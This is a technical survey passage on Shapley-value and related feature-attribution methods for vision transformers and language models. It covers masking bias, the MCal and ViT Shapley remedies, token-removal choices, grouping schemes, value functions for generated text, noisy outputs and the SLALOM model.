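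The following table gives the bias for several remedies, averaged over masking rates, from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. The first three rows are for vision transformers, where the standard way to remove an input is to replace it with a black patch. The last two are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, on multiple-choice medical questions, where a placeholder string replaces each removed word. The "other replacement" is the average colour for images and deletion for words.

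| Data | No remedy | Other replacement | Retraining on masked inputs | Attention masking | MCal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.004 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.009 |

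Attention masking increased the bias on brain scans and reduced it only slightly on the other two image sets, although it should give the same result as dropping patches because the remaining patches receive nothing from the masked ones. On the language model, masking removed most of the bias for one set of exam questions and about a quarter for the other. Deleting words reduced the bias a little on MedQA but clearly increased it on MedMCQA. So a removal method may work on one dataset and fail on another, even with the same model.

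### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy called MCal, which adjusts the network's outputs without changing the network itself. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities. MCal replaces the list of raw scores $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a list of constants. With four classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only 20 numbers in total. MCal fits them so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the model's original prediction on the clean image. The fitting takes a few seconds, and because the problem is convex, the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

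In their illustration, a masked scan gets 70% for "healthy" and 30% for "tumor", and the correction changes this to 40% and 60%. Adding 1.25 to the raw score for "tumor" would have that effect. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate, because the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is missing.

The table's comparison somewhat favors MCal, because MCal used a separate correction for each masking rate while a single retrained network handled all of them. With one correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Still, the success of such a simple fix suggests that much of the shift is regular enough to correct at the output.

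A regular shift may not distort SHAP explanations much, though. Suppose the output to explain is the difference between the raw scores for "tumor" and "healthy", and masking changes it by an amount that depends only on how many patches are missing. By linearity and symmetry, this shift changes every patch's Shapley value by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the shift depends on which patches are missing. It can also change if the output is a probability, because the same shift in raw scores changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1.

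Less bias in the predictions doesn't guarantee better explanations. Sridhar and colleagues tested whether MCal improved explanations on brain scans by keeping only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and measuring how much the model's confidence fell. It fell less with MCal, but MCal is fitted to make masked images keep their original predictions, so confidence would probably have fallen less even if the patch ranking had stayed the same.

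Sridhar and colleagues also tried MCal on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with a question about which drug had caused a patient's symptoms. After the correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by the correct drug, and less to the anatomical term "suprapubic". They say that medical experts still need to check this. MCal needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial providers don't release. It suits multiple-choice answers better than free text, because a full matrix would contain 2.5 billion numbers if each of 50,000 possible next tokens counted as a class. A diagonal matrix needs far fewer but can't mix the scores of different classes.

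### Why the results on transformers differ

The two studies used different data, ImageNet photographs and brain scans. ImageNet has no class for the absence of an object, whereas "healthy" means roughly that no tumour is visible, so removing patches from a scan may shift the prediction towards "healthy". Brain scans also contain black areas, which could make a black patch look like ordinary background. Medical scans vary less than ImageNet photographs, and a network fine-tuned on them may be more sensitive to unusual gaps.

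The type of masking explains only part of the contrast. Jain and colleagues mostly dropped patches, while the tumour example blacked them out, but attention masking also did badly on the same scans. The measures differ too. Jain and colleagues tracked how predictions spread over classes, how often they changed, and WordNet similarity, rather than the KL divergence. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how missingness bias depends on the variety of the data and on the architecture. Settling this would take an experiment that varies the data, the fine-tuning and the masking separately.

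In a third study, on Shapley values for vision transformers, Covert and colleagues removed random patches in several ways and measured how far each prediction moved from the one on the full image. Most methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. With more missing, every method without fine-tuning got worse, including attention masking. Predictions changed less for photographs of large objects than for X-rays, consistent with the difference between the other two studies.

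Shapley's rule gives every coalition size the same total weight, so about three quarters of the weight falls on coalitions with more than a quarter of the patches missing. A model can therefore look robust to the removal of a few patches while its Shapley values are still unreliable. Leave-one-out removes only one patch at a time, so it mostly avoids this problem, but it misses the importance of patches that can substitute for one another.

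### ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues' own method, ViT Shapley, deals with partial images by training a network on them. It has three steps.

1. **Mask the attention.** They withhold the missing patches at every layer, so that no information from them reaches the prediction.
2. **Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on partial images.** They pick a number of patches between 0 and 196 at random, keep that many, and train this surrogate to reproduce the original model's prediction on the full image.
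3. **Train an explainer.** This is another vision transformer, which receives the full image and outputs a score for every patch and every class in one pass.

Training makes the surrogate approximate conditional removal, because it must give the same output for all photographs that share the visible patches. If the original model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9 in half of these photographs and 0.1 in the other half, the surrogate should output 0.5.

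The explainer can be trained without exact Shapley values. It minimises the same weighted squared error as KernelSHAP's regression, with the surrogate's output as $v$, but one network learns to solve the regression for all images. If the scores don't add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the method divides the difference equally among the patches.

Covert and colleagues proved that the explainer's scores approach the exact Shapley values as its error approaches its minimum. That minimum is above zero whenever the surrogate isn't additive, and finding it would require the exact Shapley values, so the proof doesn't give a usable error estimate for a particular explainer. In their tests, one pass through the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 model evaluations. Training the explainer took roughly 19 hours on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and 60 hours on X-rays.

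"Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers" compared ViT Shapley with other methods by removing patches from most to least important and averaging the probability of the correct class as they were removed. A lower average is better, because removing important patches should reduce the probability quickly. On the photographs, ViT Shapley scored 0.691, the best competitor 0.779 and a random order 0.951. On the X-rays, the corresponding scores were 0.307, 0.537 and 0.847. Leave-one-out scored 0.917 on the photographs, barely better than random, as one would expect if many patches of a large object are interchangeable.

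These tests ran on the surrogate, which also supplied the explainer's training targets, so ViT Shapley had an advantage over methods that don't use the surrogate. ViT Shapley also did best with a separately trained classifier, which is stronger evidence. When Covert and colleagues retrained a classifier on images with the top-ranked patches removed, several competitors did better. They attribute this to the positions of the missing patches, which can reveal the object's shape. After they took away the position information, removing ViT Shapley's top-ranked patches reduced accuracy fastest when only a few patches were missing.

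The surrogate should behave almost like the original model on full images, but it differs by design on partial images, where it has learned to infer from the visible patches what the original would predict for the full image. For example, a classifier might recognise dogs only by their heads. If paws always appear with a dog's head in the photographs, the surrogate learns to predict "dog" from the paws alone. The paws then get credit even though the original model does not use them, which can happen with any form of conditional removal.

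Using the original model on partial images avoids replacing it with a retrained one, but its outputs on those images may be arbitrary. If one controls the training, it is better to train the classifier with random masking from the start and then use that same classifier. The responses to partial images then come from the model in use, although they still reflect what it has learned about which patches occur together. Covert and colleagues also tried this and found similar benefits. For a model that is already in use, any retrained version is a different model, and the two may rely on different patches even if they agree on full images.

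### Filling the gaps or grouping the patches

Inpainting fills the missing area with realistic content from an image generator, so the classifier's input contains no black squares. Sridhar and colleagues warn that such methods are often complex and can introduce artefacts. If part of a tumour remains visible, the generator may complete it, and the removed part then looks unimportant. If the gap covers the entire tumour, a generator trained mostly on healthy brains will probably fill it with healthy tissue. Either way, the scores depend partly on the generator. Inpainting also takes considerable computation, since one explanation with 2,048 coalitions and ten fillings for each needs 20,480 generated images.

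Inpainting also doesn't prevent neighbouring patches from sharing credit. Treating a whole object as one input unit addresses this more directly. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023) do this in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* for models that describe images or answer questions about them. They break down the activations from a late layer of the model's image encoder into a small number of recurring patterns. Each pattern corresponds to a region of the image, and one extra region covers the rest.

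In one example, a model answers "drinking" when asked what a person in a photograph is doing. A square grid splits the glass among several patches, but this method keeps most of it in one region. With 11 regions, one can evaluate all 2,048 coalitions. A 4 × 4 grid has 65,536, and Cafagna and colleagues show that finer grids can give unreliable explanations if one still evaluates only 2,048.

The regions come from the model's own features and don't always match objects. Some follow the edges and corners of the picture. Regions can also overlap, although in a sample of 1,000 images the overlap covered only 0.77% of the pixels on average. Assigning the overlapping pixels to one region sometimes changed the explanation visibly. Because each region gets only one score, the method can't show which part of the region mattered. Cafagna and colleagues shade each region by the strength of the model's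 activations, but that shading doesn't measure the effect of removing part of the region.

Removing larger regions still produces unnatural inputs. ResNet-50 showed substantial missingness bias even when Jain and colleagues blacked out superpixels (irregular groups of similar neighbouring pixels) instead of squares. Removing an object along its outline also leaves its shape visible, so a model may still recognise a glass from the shape of the gap.

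## Removing tokens from a prompt and scoring the generated text

Words can be harder to remove than image patches because taking out one word may reverse the meaning of the rest. The output is also text, so SHAP has no obvious number to divide among the words of the prompt.

### Four ways to remove "not"

Suppose a language model completes the prompt "The dog is not friendly, so you should" with "keep your distance". The table shows what four kinds of removal do to the word "not".

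| Kind of removal | Resulting prompt | What else changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | The dog is friendly, so you should | The meaning reverses, and every later word moves forward by one position |
| Placeholder | The dog is ___ friendly, so you should | Positions stay the same, but the gap holds a token that rarely or never occurs there in ordinary text |
| Attention masking | The dog is (gap) friendly, so you should | The meaning reverses, but later words keep their positions |
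| Plausible replacement | The dog is very friendly, so you should | The sentence stays natural, but the new word has a meaning of its own |

Attention masking works much like deletion. If no other position can attend to "not" at any layer, the model computes what it would compute for "The dog is friendly", apart from the gap in the position numbers. Both methods therefore compare a prompt about an unfriendly dog with one about a friendly dog. Neither shows how the model would respond to a prompt with no information about the dog's temper, which is what "removing information" suggests.

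SHAP also needs the model's output on much smaller coalitions, where deletion can create new phrases. Keeping only "not" and "so" gives "not so", which has a meaning that neither word had in the prompt. Deleting "is" leaves "The dog not friendly", which is ungrammatical but easy to understand.

The effect of a placeholder depends on the model. BERT was originally trained to fill in blanks, using a special mask token. Most text generators have no such token, so people use an ordinary string such as an underscore, or the padding token that software adds to make texts the same length. Software normally hides padding from attention, and if it does so here, using the padding token has the same effect as attention masking.

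Replacing tokens with plausible words avoids strange text, but the new words can affect the output themselves. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, gives the example of a BERT classifier that labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" negative. The probability of a negative label is still 0.71 if "vague" replaces "confusing", but only 0.03 if "brief" does. Changing "plot" to "practice" as well, to give "practice is fun but brief", raises the probability from 0.03 to 0.51. Putting "plot" back then appears to lower it by 0.48, mostly because "practice" had raised it.

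Tokens often aren't whole words, which causes a further difficulty. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "grandpa" into "grand" and "pa". Removing one piece leaves a different word or a fragment. If a program deletes some letters and then retokenizes the text, the remaining letters may also form different tokens.

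A method from Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, shows how much the pieces of a word depend on one another. It removes one token at a time and averages over every token $w$ in the vocabulary that could fill the gap. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score is

$$A = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{rest of } p)\; P(r \mid p \text{ with } w \text{ in the gap})}.$$

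The weights $P(w \mid \text{rest of } p)$ come from the model, by Bayes' rule. Suppose "keep your distance" has a probability of 0.2 after the original prompt and 0.01 with any other word in place of "not", and that the rest of the prompt makes "not" 30% likely. The weighted sum is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067, and the score is ln(0.2/0.067), or about 1.1. If deleting "not" also gives a probability of 0.01, comparing the original prompt with the deletion would give a score of ln 20, or about 3.0.

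The sum includes the original word, so the score can't exceed the negative logarithm of that word's probability, here 1.2, however strongly the model responds to the word. A token that the context makes nearly certain therefore can't get a clearly positive score. This fits the finding by Shilpika and colleagues that, in eight small models, scores near zero mostly occurred where the model predicted few possible replacements. The label "Question", a single token, scored high, while "Passage" scored lower. The models split "Passage" into two tokens, and "age" is easy to predict after "Pass".

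### Models that have never seen the reduced text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared these four kinds of removal and a fifth, which replaces a token's vector with zeros. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each, to classify film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Because every method removed the same tokens, they took lower accuracy as a sign that the resulting text was further from the training data.

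Attention masking and the mask token gave the highest accuracy. Deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than attention masking, and zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Plausible replacement was regularly more than 10 points below the best method, even though it produces the most natural sentences. Accuracy here means giving the original label, and replacing words may change which label is correct. Accuracy therefore probably falls when the meaning changes as well as when the text is unfamiliar.

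Hase and colleagues object that explanations made by removing inputs can partly reflect the random seed, while people expect them to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with the mask token. The mask token never occurred in the classification data, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and on design choices. Every explanation subtracts that output from the output for the original word, so it depends on them too. Other researchers had already objected that removing inputs confuses two causes of a drop in confidence, the lost information and the strange input. Hase and colleagues found this objection insufficient because, for one trained model, the drop has a single cause, which is that someone replaced the input.

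To fix this, they added a reduced copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. But like ViT Shapley's surrogate, the model is also trained to predict the original label from the remaining tokens. If a reduced copy drops a "not", the model is trained to give the positive sentence the label of the negated one.

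Retraining has not clearly worked for larger text generators. When Sridhar and colleagues tried it on Llama, it barely reduced missingness bias on medical questions, while MCal reduced it much more. People who use a commercial model usually can't retrain it in this way. Most later methods for generated text still remove parts of the prompt, even though this produces unusual inputs.

### Words, sentences and documents

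Grouping tokens avoids some accidental changes in meaning. If "not friendly" is one input unit, no coalition can contain "friendly" without "not". Amara and colleagues suggest grouping at least the tokens of each word. Larger groups have the same advantages and drawbacks as image regions.

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) scores each word separately but uses grammar to limit which coalitions of other words it is added to. A parser arranges the sentence as a tree, with each word below the word it depends on. For "The dog is not friendly", suppose "is" is at the top, with "dog", "not" and "friendly" below it, and "The" below "dog". The score for "not" is the average of what it adds to five coalitions: the empty one, "is" alone, and "is" with "dog", with "friendly" or with both. Ordinary Shapley values would use all 16 coalitions of the other four words, including "friendly"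 without "is".

SyntaxShap's scores don't add up to the total because the method averages over a restricted set of coalitions with equal weights. The paper attributes the mismatch to the non-linearity of language models, but ordinary Shapley values add up to the total for any value function, however non-linear.

Amara and colleagues tested the method on two older models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They kept the highest-scoring half of the words and masked the rest. The table shows how much this changed the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens, so lower is better. Generics is a set of general statements, and ROCStories consists of sentences from short everyday stories.

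| Method | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.350 | 0.357 |

SyntaxShap scored best on Mistral but below the simpler methods on GPT-2. On Mistral, ordinary Shapley values and leave-one-out did worse than random scores, which raises doubts about the test or its implementation. SyntaxShap's advantage on Mistral is hard to interpret until someone explains those low scores. The methods kept the same order when Amara and colleagues replaced the masked words with random ones, so the result didn't depend much on the kind of removal.

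They also looked at 22 prompts where Mistral's prediction contradicted a negation, such as "father" after "A father is not a". They expected the negation to get a low score, but SyntaxShap ranked it first in more than 80% of cases. They concluded that the model's reasoning differs from people's. A simpler possibility is that "not" changed the probability of "father" a good deal but left it the most likely next word. The score measures the change in probability, so a word can score high even when the prediction contradicts it.

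For long inputs, documents are the obvious groups. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) explains answers to questions that come with many retrieved passages, up to 20,000 tokens in total. It first scores whole documents, then the sentences in only those documents whose scores exceed a threshold, and finally the words in the important sentences. It removes text by replacing it with padding tokens.

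Much of the remaining speed-up comes from speculative decoding. Most coalitions produce the same answer as an earlier one, so the method stores these answers and checks in a single pass whether the model would give one of them again. It generates text token by token only when this check fails, and the answers stay the same. With ten documents and 100 sampled orders, an ordinary Shapley estimate took 12 to 20 hours per question on one graphics processor, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour.

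However, the threshold can hide redundant evidence. If any one of twelve retrieved documents is enough to give the answer, each gets a twelfth of the credit, or about 8%. With a threshold of 10% of the total, the method would open none of them.

Enouen and colleagues also used the scores to reorder the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this raised the area under the recall curve from 84.2 to 88.5, but ranking by attention weights did almost as well, at 88.4. On another dataset with sparser labels, reordering by the scores lowered the area from 80.2 to 77.3. These results concern whether a passage is relevant to the question, so they don't test whether the model used it.

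The choice of groups changes the scores even if every calculation is exact. Suppose the question is whether Ada or Ben is older. One document gives Ada's birth year in one sentence, and another gives Ben's only through three sentences that the model has to combine. The model answers correctly if it has all four sentences and fails otherwise.

| Input units | Ada's sentence | Each of Ben's sentences | Ben's document in total |
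| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Documents | 1/2 | not scored | 1/2 |
| Documents, then sentences within them | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The last row shows the Owen value, which extends the Shapley value to players in groups. TextGenSHAP builds on it. The model and the text are the same in every row, but Ada's sentence is either as important as each of Ben's or three times as important, depending on the row. The documents are equally important in two of the rows, while one is clearly more important in the other.

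In programming tasks, the groups can follow the structure of the code. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, which divides source code into the function's declaration and its top-level statements. If the input is a written description of the program, a second language model divides it into requirements. Across ten attempts at this step for each description, the most common division appeared 86% of the time on average, but only 20% of the time for some descriptions. For a few prompts, then, the set of parts to be scored is partly random.

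FeatureSHAP deletes groups of tokens and compares the new output with the original. Vitale and colleagues tested it by inserting irrelevant text, such as a sentence about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. They kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, so the inserted text should get almost no credit. When the text came from another prompt in the same dataset, which is harder to recognise as noise, its average share of the credit was between 0.009 and 0.035, depending on the model and task. TokenSHAP, a 2024 method that scores every token, gave the same text between 0.049 and 0.123.

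This is a real improvement, but the test is easy in one respect. Because of how the cases were chosen, removing only the inserted piece never changes the output, so leave-one-out would always score it exactly zero. A Shapley value also counts smaller coalitions, where a stray requirement may well affect the code, so a small positive score could be correct.

### Which number to divide

For a classifier, the value of a coalition is usually the probability of a class, but for a model that generates text such as "keep your distance", several quantities could serve as the value.

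A method with access to the token probabilities can keep the original output fixed and measure how likely it is after each reduced prompt. The probability of the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "keep" has a probability of 0.25 and the next two tokens have 0.9 each, the product is about 0.2. Most methods take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

Scoring the output by log-probability instead of probability gives more influence to the strangest inputs. Coalitions with only a few words tend to make the original output very unlikely, and the log scale magnifies differences between small probabilities. A fall from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1, although the second is a hundred times larger as a difference in probability.

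The probability of the original output depends on its exact wording. If removing a word from the prompt makes the model write "avoid it" instead of "keep your distance", that probability falls and the removed word gets credit, although the advice is the same. In a long answer, many tokens concern style and phrasing, so a prompt word that affects only the tone can get a high score.

Enouen and colleagues let the answer vary. They treat each possible answer as a candidate in an election and each part of the prompt as a voter. They credit a part with the increase in an answer's probability when that part is added. The method doesn't need a list of answers in advance. But it ignores decreases, so the scores for one answer can add up to more than its total change in probability. It also counts differently worded answers as separate candidates, even if they mean the same thing.

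This approach often has limited use with commercial models. Shilpika and colleagues note that token probabilities are easy to get from a model run locally, as opposed to one used through a chatbot or a company's interface. Their method also needs the probability of text the user has chosen, after prompts the user has altered, so a list of the most likely tokens in the model's own reply isn't enough.

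Similarity scores need only the generated text, so they work with any model. The method generates a new output for each coalition and measures how similar it is to the original. The simplest measures count shared words, and they can rate phrases with opposite meanings as more similar than phrases with similar meanings. Using word counts, "keep your distance" has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "not keep your distance" and 0 with "avoid it".

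Better measures compare the meanings of words, or their vectors in another network. FeatureSHAP uses one of these measures for text and CodeBLEU for code. CodeBLEU also compares the two programs' structure and data flow. Vitale and colleagues considered checking whether the code passes its tests, but if the original and altered programs both fail, both score zero, which leaves no difference to divide among the parts of the prompt. Similarity scores avoid this problem, but a program with one wrong comparison operator can score as almost identical to a correct one.

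Similarity is also a narrower measure than people may expect. The full prompt always gets the maximum score because its output is compared with itself. A word's score therefore measures how much the word helps to reproduce the whole reply. It doesn't show which part of the reply the word affected, or whether the word made the advice more or less cautious.

To address a specific question, another language model can judge the outputs. For example, it could rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each output advises caution, and that rating could be divided among the words of the prompt. "Avoid it" and "keep your distance" should then get similar ratings. However, the scores depend on the judge as well as the model being explained, and any inconsistency in the ratings is also divided among the words. A rating of caution alone also misses any other changes in the output.

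For comparison, Vitale and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to assign the importance scores directly, without removing any of the prompt. It gave pieces of text inserted from other prompts average shares of 0.014 to 0.031, about the same as FeatureSHAP did. They point out that it could recognise an inserted piece simply because it didn't fit. GPT-5-mini had seen only the prompt and the output, so doing well on this test doesn't require knowledge of how the explained model responds to its input.

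### Outputs that change from run to run

A text generator usually samples its tokens, so the same coalition can get a different value each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyzes how this affects the Shapley properties.

Suppose a prompt has two units, $a$ and $b$. The value with neither is 0 and the value with both is 1, every time. The value of $a$ alone is 0.6 on the first run and 0.4 on the second, and the value of $b$ alone is 0.3 and then 0.5. A program that computes the score for $a$ first uses the first runs:

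$$\phi_a = \tfrac12(0.6 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.3) = 0.65.$$

It then runs the model again to get the score for $b$:

$$\phi_b = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.4) = 0.55.$$

The scores sum to 1.2, but they should sum to 1. In the usual proof of efficiency, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Here the added and subtracted values are separate random draws, so they don't cancel.

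Caching solves this by storing the first value for each coalition and reusing it everywhere. The score for $a$ is still 0.65, and the score for $b$ becomes ½ × 0.3 + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.35. These sum to 1, but only because both scores use the same random draw. If the program had stored the second values instead, the scores would have been 0.45 and 0.55, and $b$ would have ranked first.

Naudot and colleagues compare the plain and cached versions with two that need fewer model calls, leave-one-out and a sliding window. The sliding window takes a few neighbouring units, computes Shapley values among them while keeping the rest of the prompt, moves by one unit, and averages the results. The table shows which properties they proved for each version and roughly how many model calls it needs for ten units.

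| Version | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Calls for 10 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Cached | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of 3 | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

The two "yes" entries for the plain version mean only that units which show equal effects in every run get equal scores, and that a unit which shows no effect in any run gets zero. These conditions will rarely hold when outputs are random. Two units that are equally important on average will usually get different scores, and a unit that has no influence on the model will usually get a small score from noise. The same applies to leave-one-out and the sliding window whenever the outputs vary.

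Even without randomness, the sliding window can give different scores to units that play the same role. Suppose a prompt has five units and the value is 1 if the first two are both present and 0 otherwise. With a window of three, the first unit appears in one window and gets 0.5. The second gets 0.5 in that window and 1 in the next, where the first is always present, so its average is 0.75. The total is 1.25. If either the first or the last unit were enough to give a value of 1, both would get zero because no window contains both. The order of the facts in a prompt can therefore change how important they look.

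Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was a unit, and the value of a coalition was the similarity between the model's answer to those symptoms and its answer to the full list. They used the plain version as the standard. As the number of symptoms grew, the cached scores agreed with it most consistently. Leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and the window of three was in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the plain and cached versions, and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window of three.

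The results support the window as a compromise when there are too many units for the full calculation. But the standard was a noisy estimate, so some of the disagreement must come from random draws in the plain version. The comparison also used cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the scores. A method that doubled every score would still agree perfectly, so the comparison can't show how much the failure of efficiency matters in practice. The experiment used one model at a fairly low level of randomness, and more varied outputs could make the differences larger.

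Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is. Running the model several times on each coalition and averaging the results reduces the noise, but they note that this doesn't restore efficiency if the program draws new samples for each score. Efficiency is restored if the program stores each average and reuses it. In the example with two units, the averages are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, which give scores of 0.55 and 0.45. Averaging takes several times as many model calls, and the spread between runs is still worth reporting beside the scores.

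The original answer is usually a random draw too. If the model had first written "call the owner" instead of "keep your distance", every similarity would be measured against a different text, and averaging over the coalitions wouldn't correct for that. In their position paper, Amara and colleagues suggest explaining the probabilities of all the likely next tokens rather than just the sampled one. This removes the dependence on a single draw, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and covers only one token of the answer at a time.

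## Whether one score per input can describe a transformer

Suppose one spam filter flags any message that contains "prize" or "winner", and another flags only messages that contain both. A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. Both filters flag the message "prize winner", and each of its words gets these scores:

| Filter | Shapley value of each word | Leave-one-out score of each word |
| --- | --- | --- |
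| Needs either word | 0.5 | 0 |
| Needs both words | 0.5 | 1 |

As with the patches of the dog, Shapley values don't distinguish interchangeable inputs from inputs that are all needed. Leave-one-out does, but in the either-or filter it scores both words 0, the same as a word the filter ignores.

### Why attention does not add

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that one score per token suits transformers especially badly. An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and sums the weights:

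$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i).$$

If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 at every position and $b$ is 0, the output is 1.5 for one copy, 3 for two and 4.5 for three. Attention takes a weighted average instead of a sum. Three copies of "perfect" have identical value vectors and their attention weights sum to one, so the average is the same vector as for a single copy. The rest of the network receives the same input, so the output doesn't change.

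Their Proposition 4.1 uses this to show that a one-layer transformer without positional encodings cannot match an additive model in which some token has a nonzero weight at the second position or later. If the maximum text length is at least two tokens, no setting of the transformer's parameters makes the two agree on every text up to that length. The proof compares a text of $j-1$ copies of the token with a text of $j$ copies, where $j \geq 2$ is a position at which the token's weight is nonzero. The additive outputs differ by that weight, while the transformer's outputs are equal. The only additive models not ruled out are those that are constant or depend only on the first token.

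More layers don't help. Identical vectors that enter a layer come out identical, so the next layer again averages copies of one vector.

Real transformers have positional encodings, so in principle they can tell three copies from two. Leemann and colleagues argue that the network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which no network of reasonable size could learn. The proof doesn't cover this claim about learning.

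The proof also depends on comparing texts of different lengths. At a fixed length, a transformer that spreads its attention evenly can output the average of the tokens' contributions, which is additive because the number of tokens doesn't change. The result therefore applies most directly to deletion, attention masking and dropped patches, which change how many tokens receive attention. Replacing words with a placeholder keeps that number constant, so the theorem doesn't rule out an additive response to such replacements.

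Leemann and colleagues tested transformers with positional encodings, including BERT and GPT-2, on artificial data. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, gave each word a weight from −1.5 to 1.5, and drew each text's label according to the sum of its word weights. On texts that only repeated the word "perfect", the trained transformers gave almost the same output for any number of copies, however many layers they had. Small fully connected networks, which have no attention, followed the additive rule fairly well.

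The true weight of "perfect" was 1.5, and KernelSHAP's scores for a fully connected network came close to that at every length. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. This is expected when the output is constant, because the efficiency property splits it among more copies as the text grows. These scores misstate the rule in the data, but they may describe BERT correctly, since BERT hadn't learned the rule. Random texts of about 15 words almost never consist of one repeated word, so the test shows how the models extrapolate.

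### Two numbers per token

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM). It gives each token a value $u$, which is the output for that token alone, and an importance $s$, which determines how much the token counts beside others:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, u(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

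$F$ is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a positive label to that of a negative one. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

Suppose a text has two tokens with values 2 and −1, and their importances give them softmax weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The output is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−1) = −0.25. If the output for an empty text is 0, the Shapley values are

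$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(-0.25 + 1) = 1.375,$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(-1 - 0) + \tfrac12(-0.25 - 2) = -1.625.$$

They add up to −0.25, as they should. But subtracting a token's score from the full output doesn't give the output without that token, because the remaining token takes over all the attention:

| Token removed | Actual output | Output minus Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
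| Value 2 | −1 | −1.625 |
| Value −1 | 2 | 1.375 |

SLALOM needs at least one token, so the value of 0 for the empty text is an extra assumption. Raising that value by 1 would lower both Shapley values by 0.5 without changing the output on any non-empty text.

A transformer can represent any SLALOM exactly. If a model is a SLALOM and isn't constant, $2V - 1$ outputs are enough to recover the value and importance of every token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The output for a one-token text is that token's value. For a text of two tokens with different values, the output lies between those values, and its position gives the tokens' relative importance. This method is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to larger samples, either of random two-token texts or of the text to be explained with some tokens removed.

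In one test of how well explanations predict outputs, up to ten random tokens were removed from a text. The version of SLALOM fitted to such removals had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. KernelSHAP was at a disadvantage because it also has to fit nearly empty texts. In another test, which used only the order of the scores, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 and LIME scored 0.094 (lower is better). With 5,000 samples, SLALOM took two to four seconds per text and SHAP took nearly twelve.

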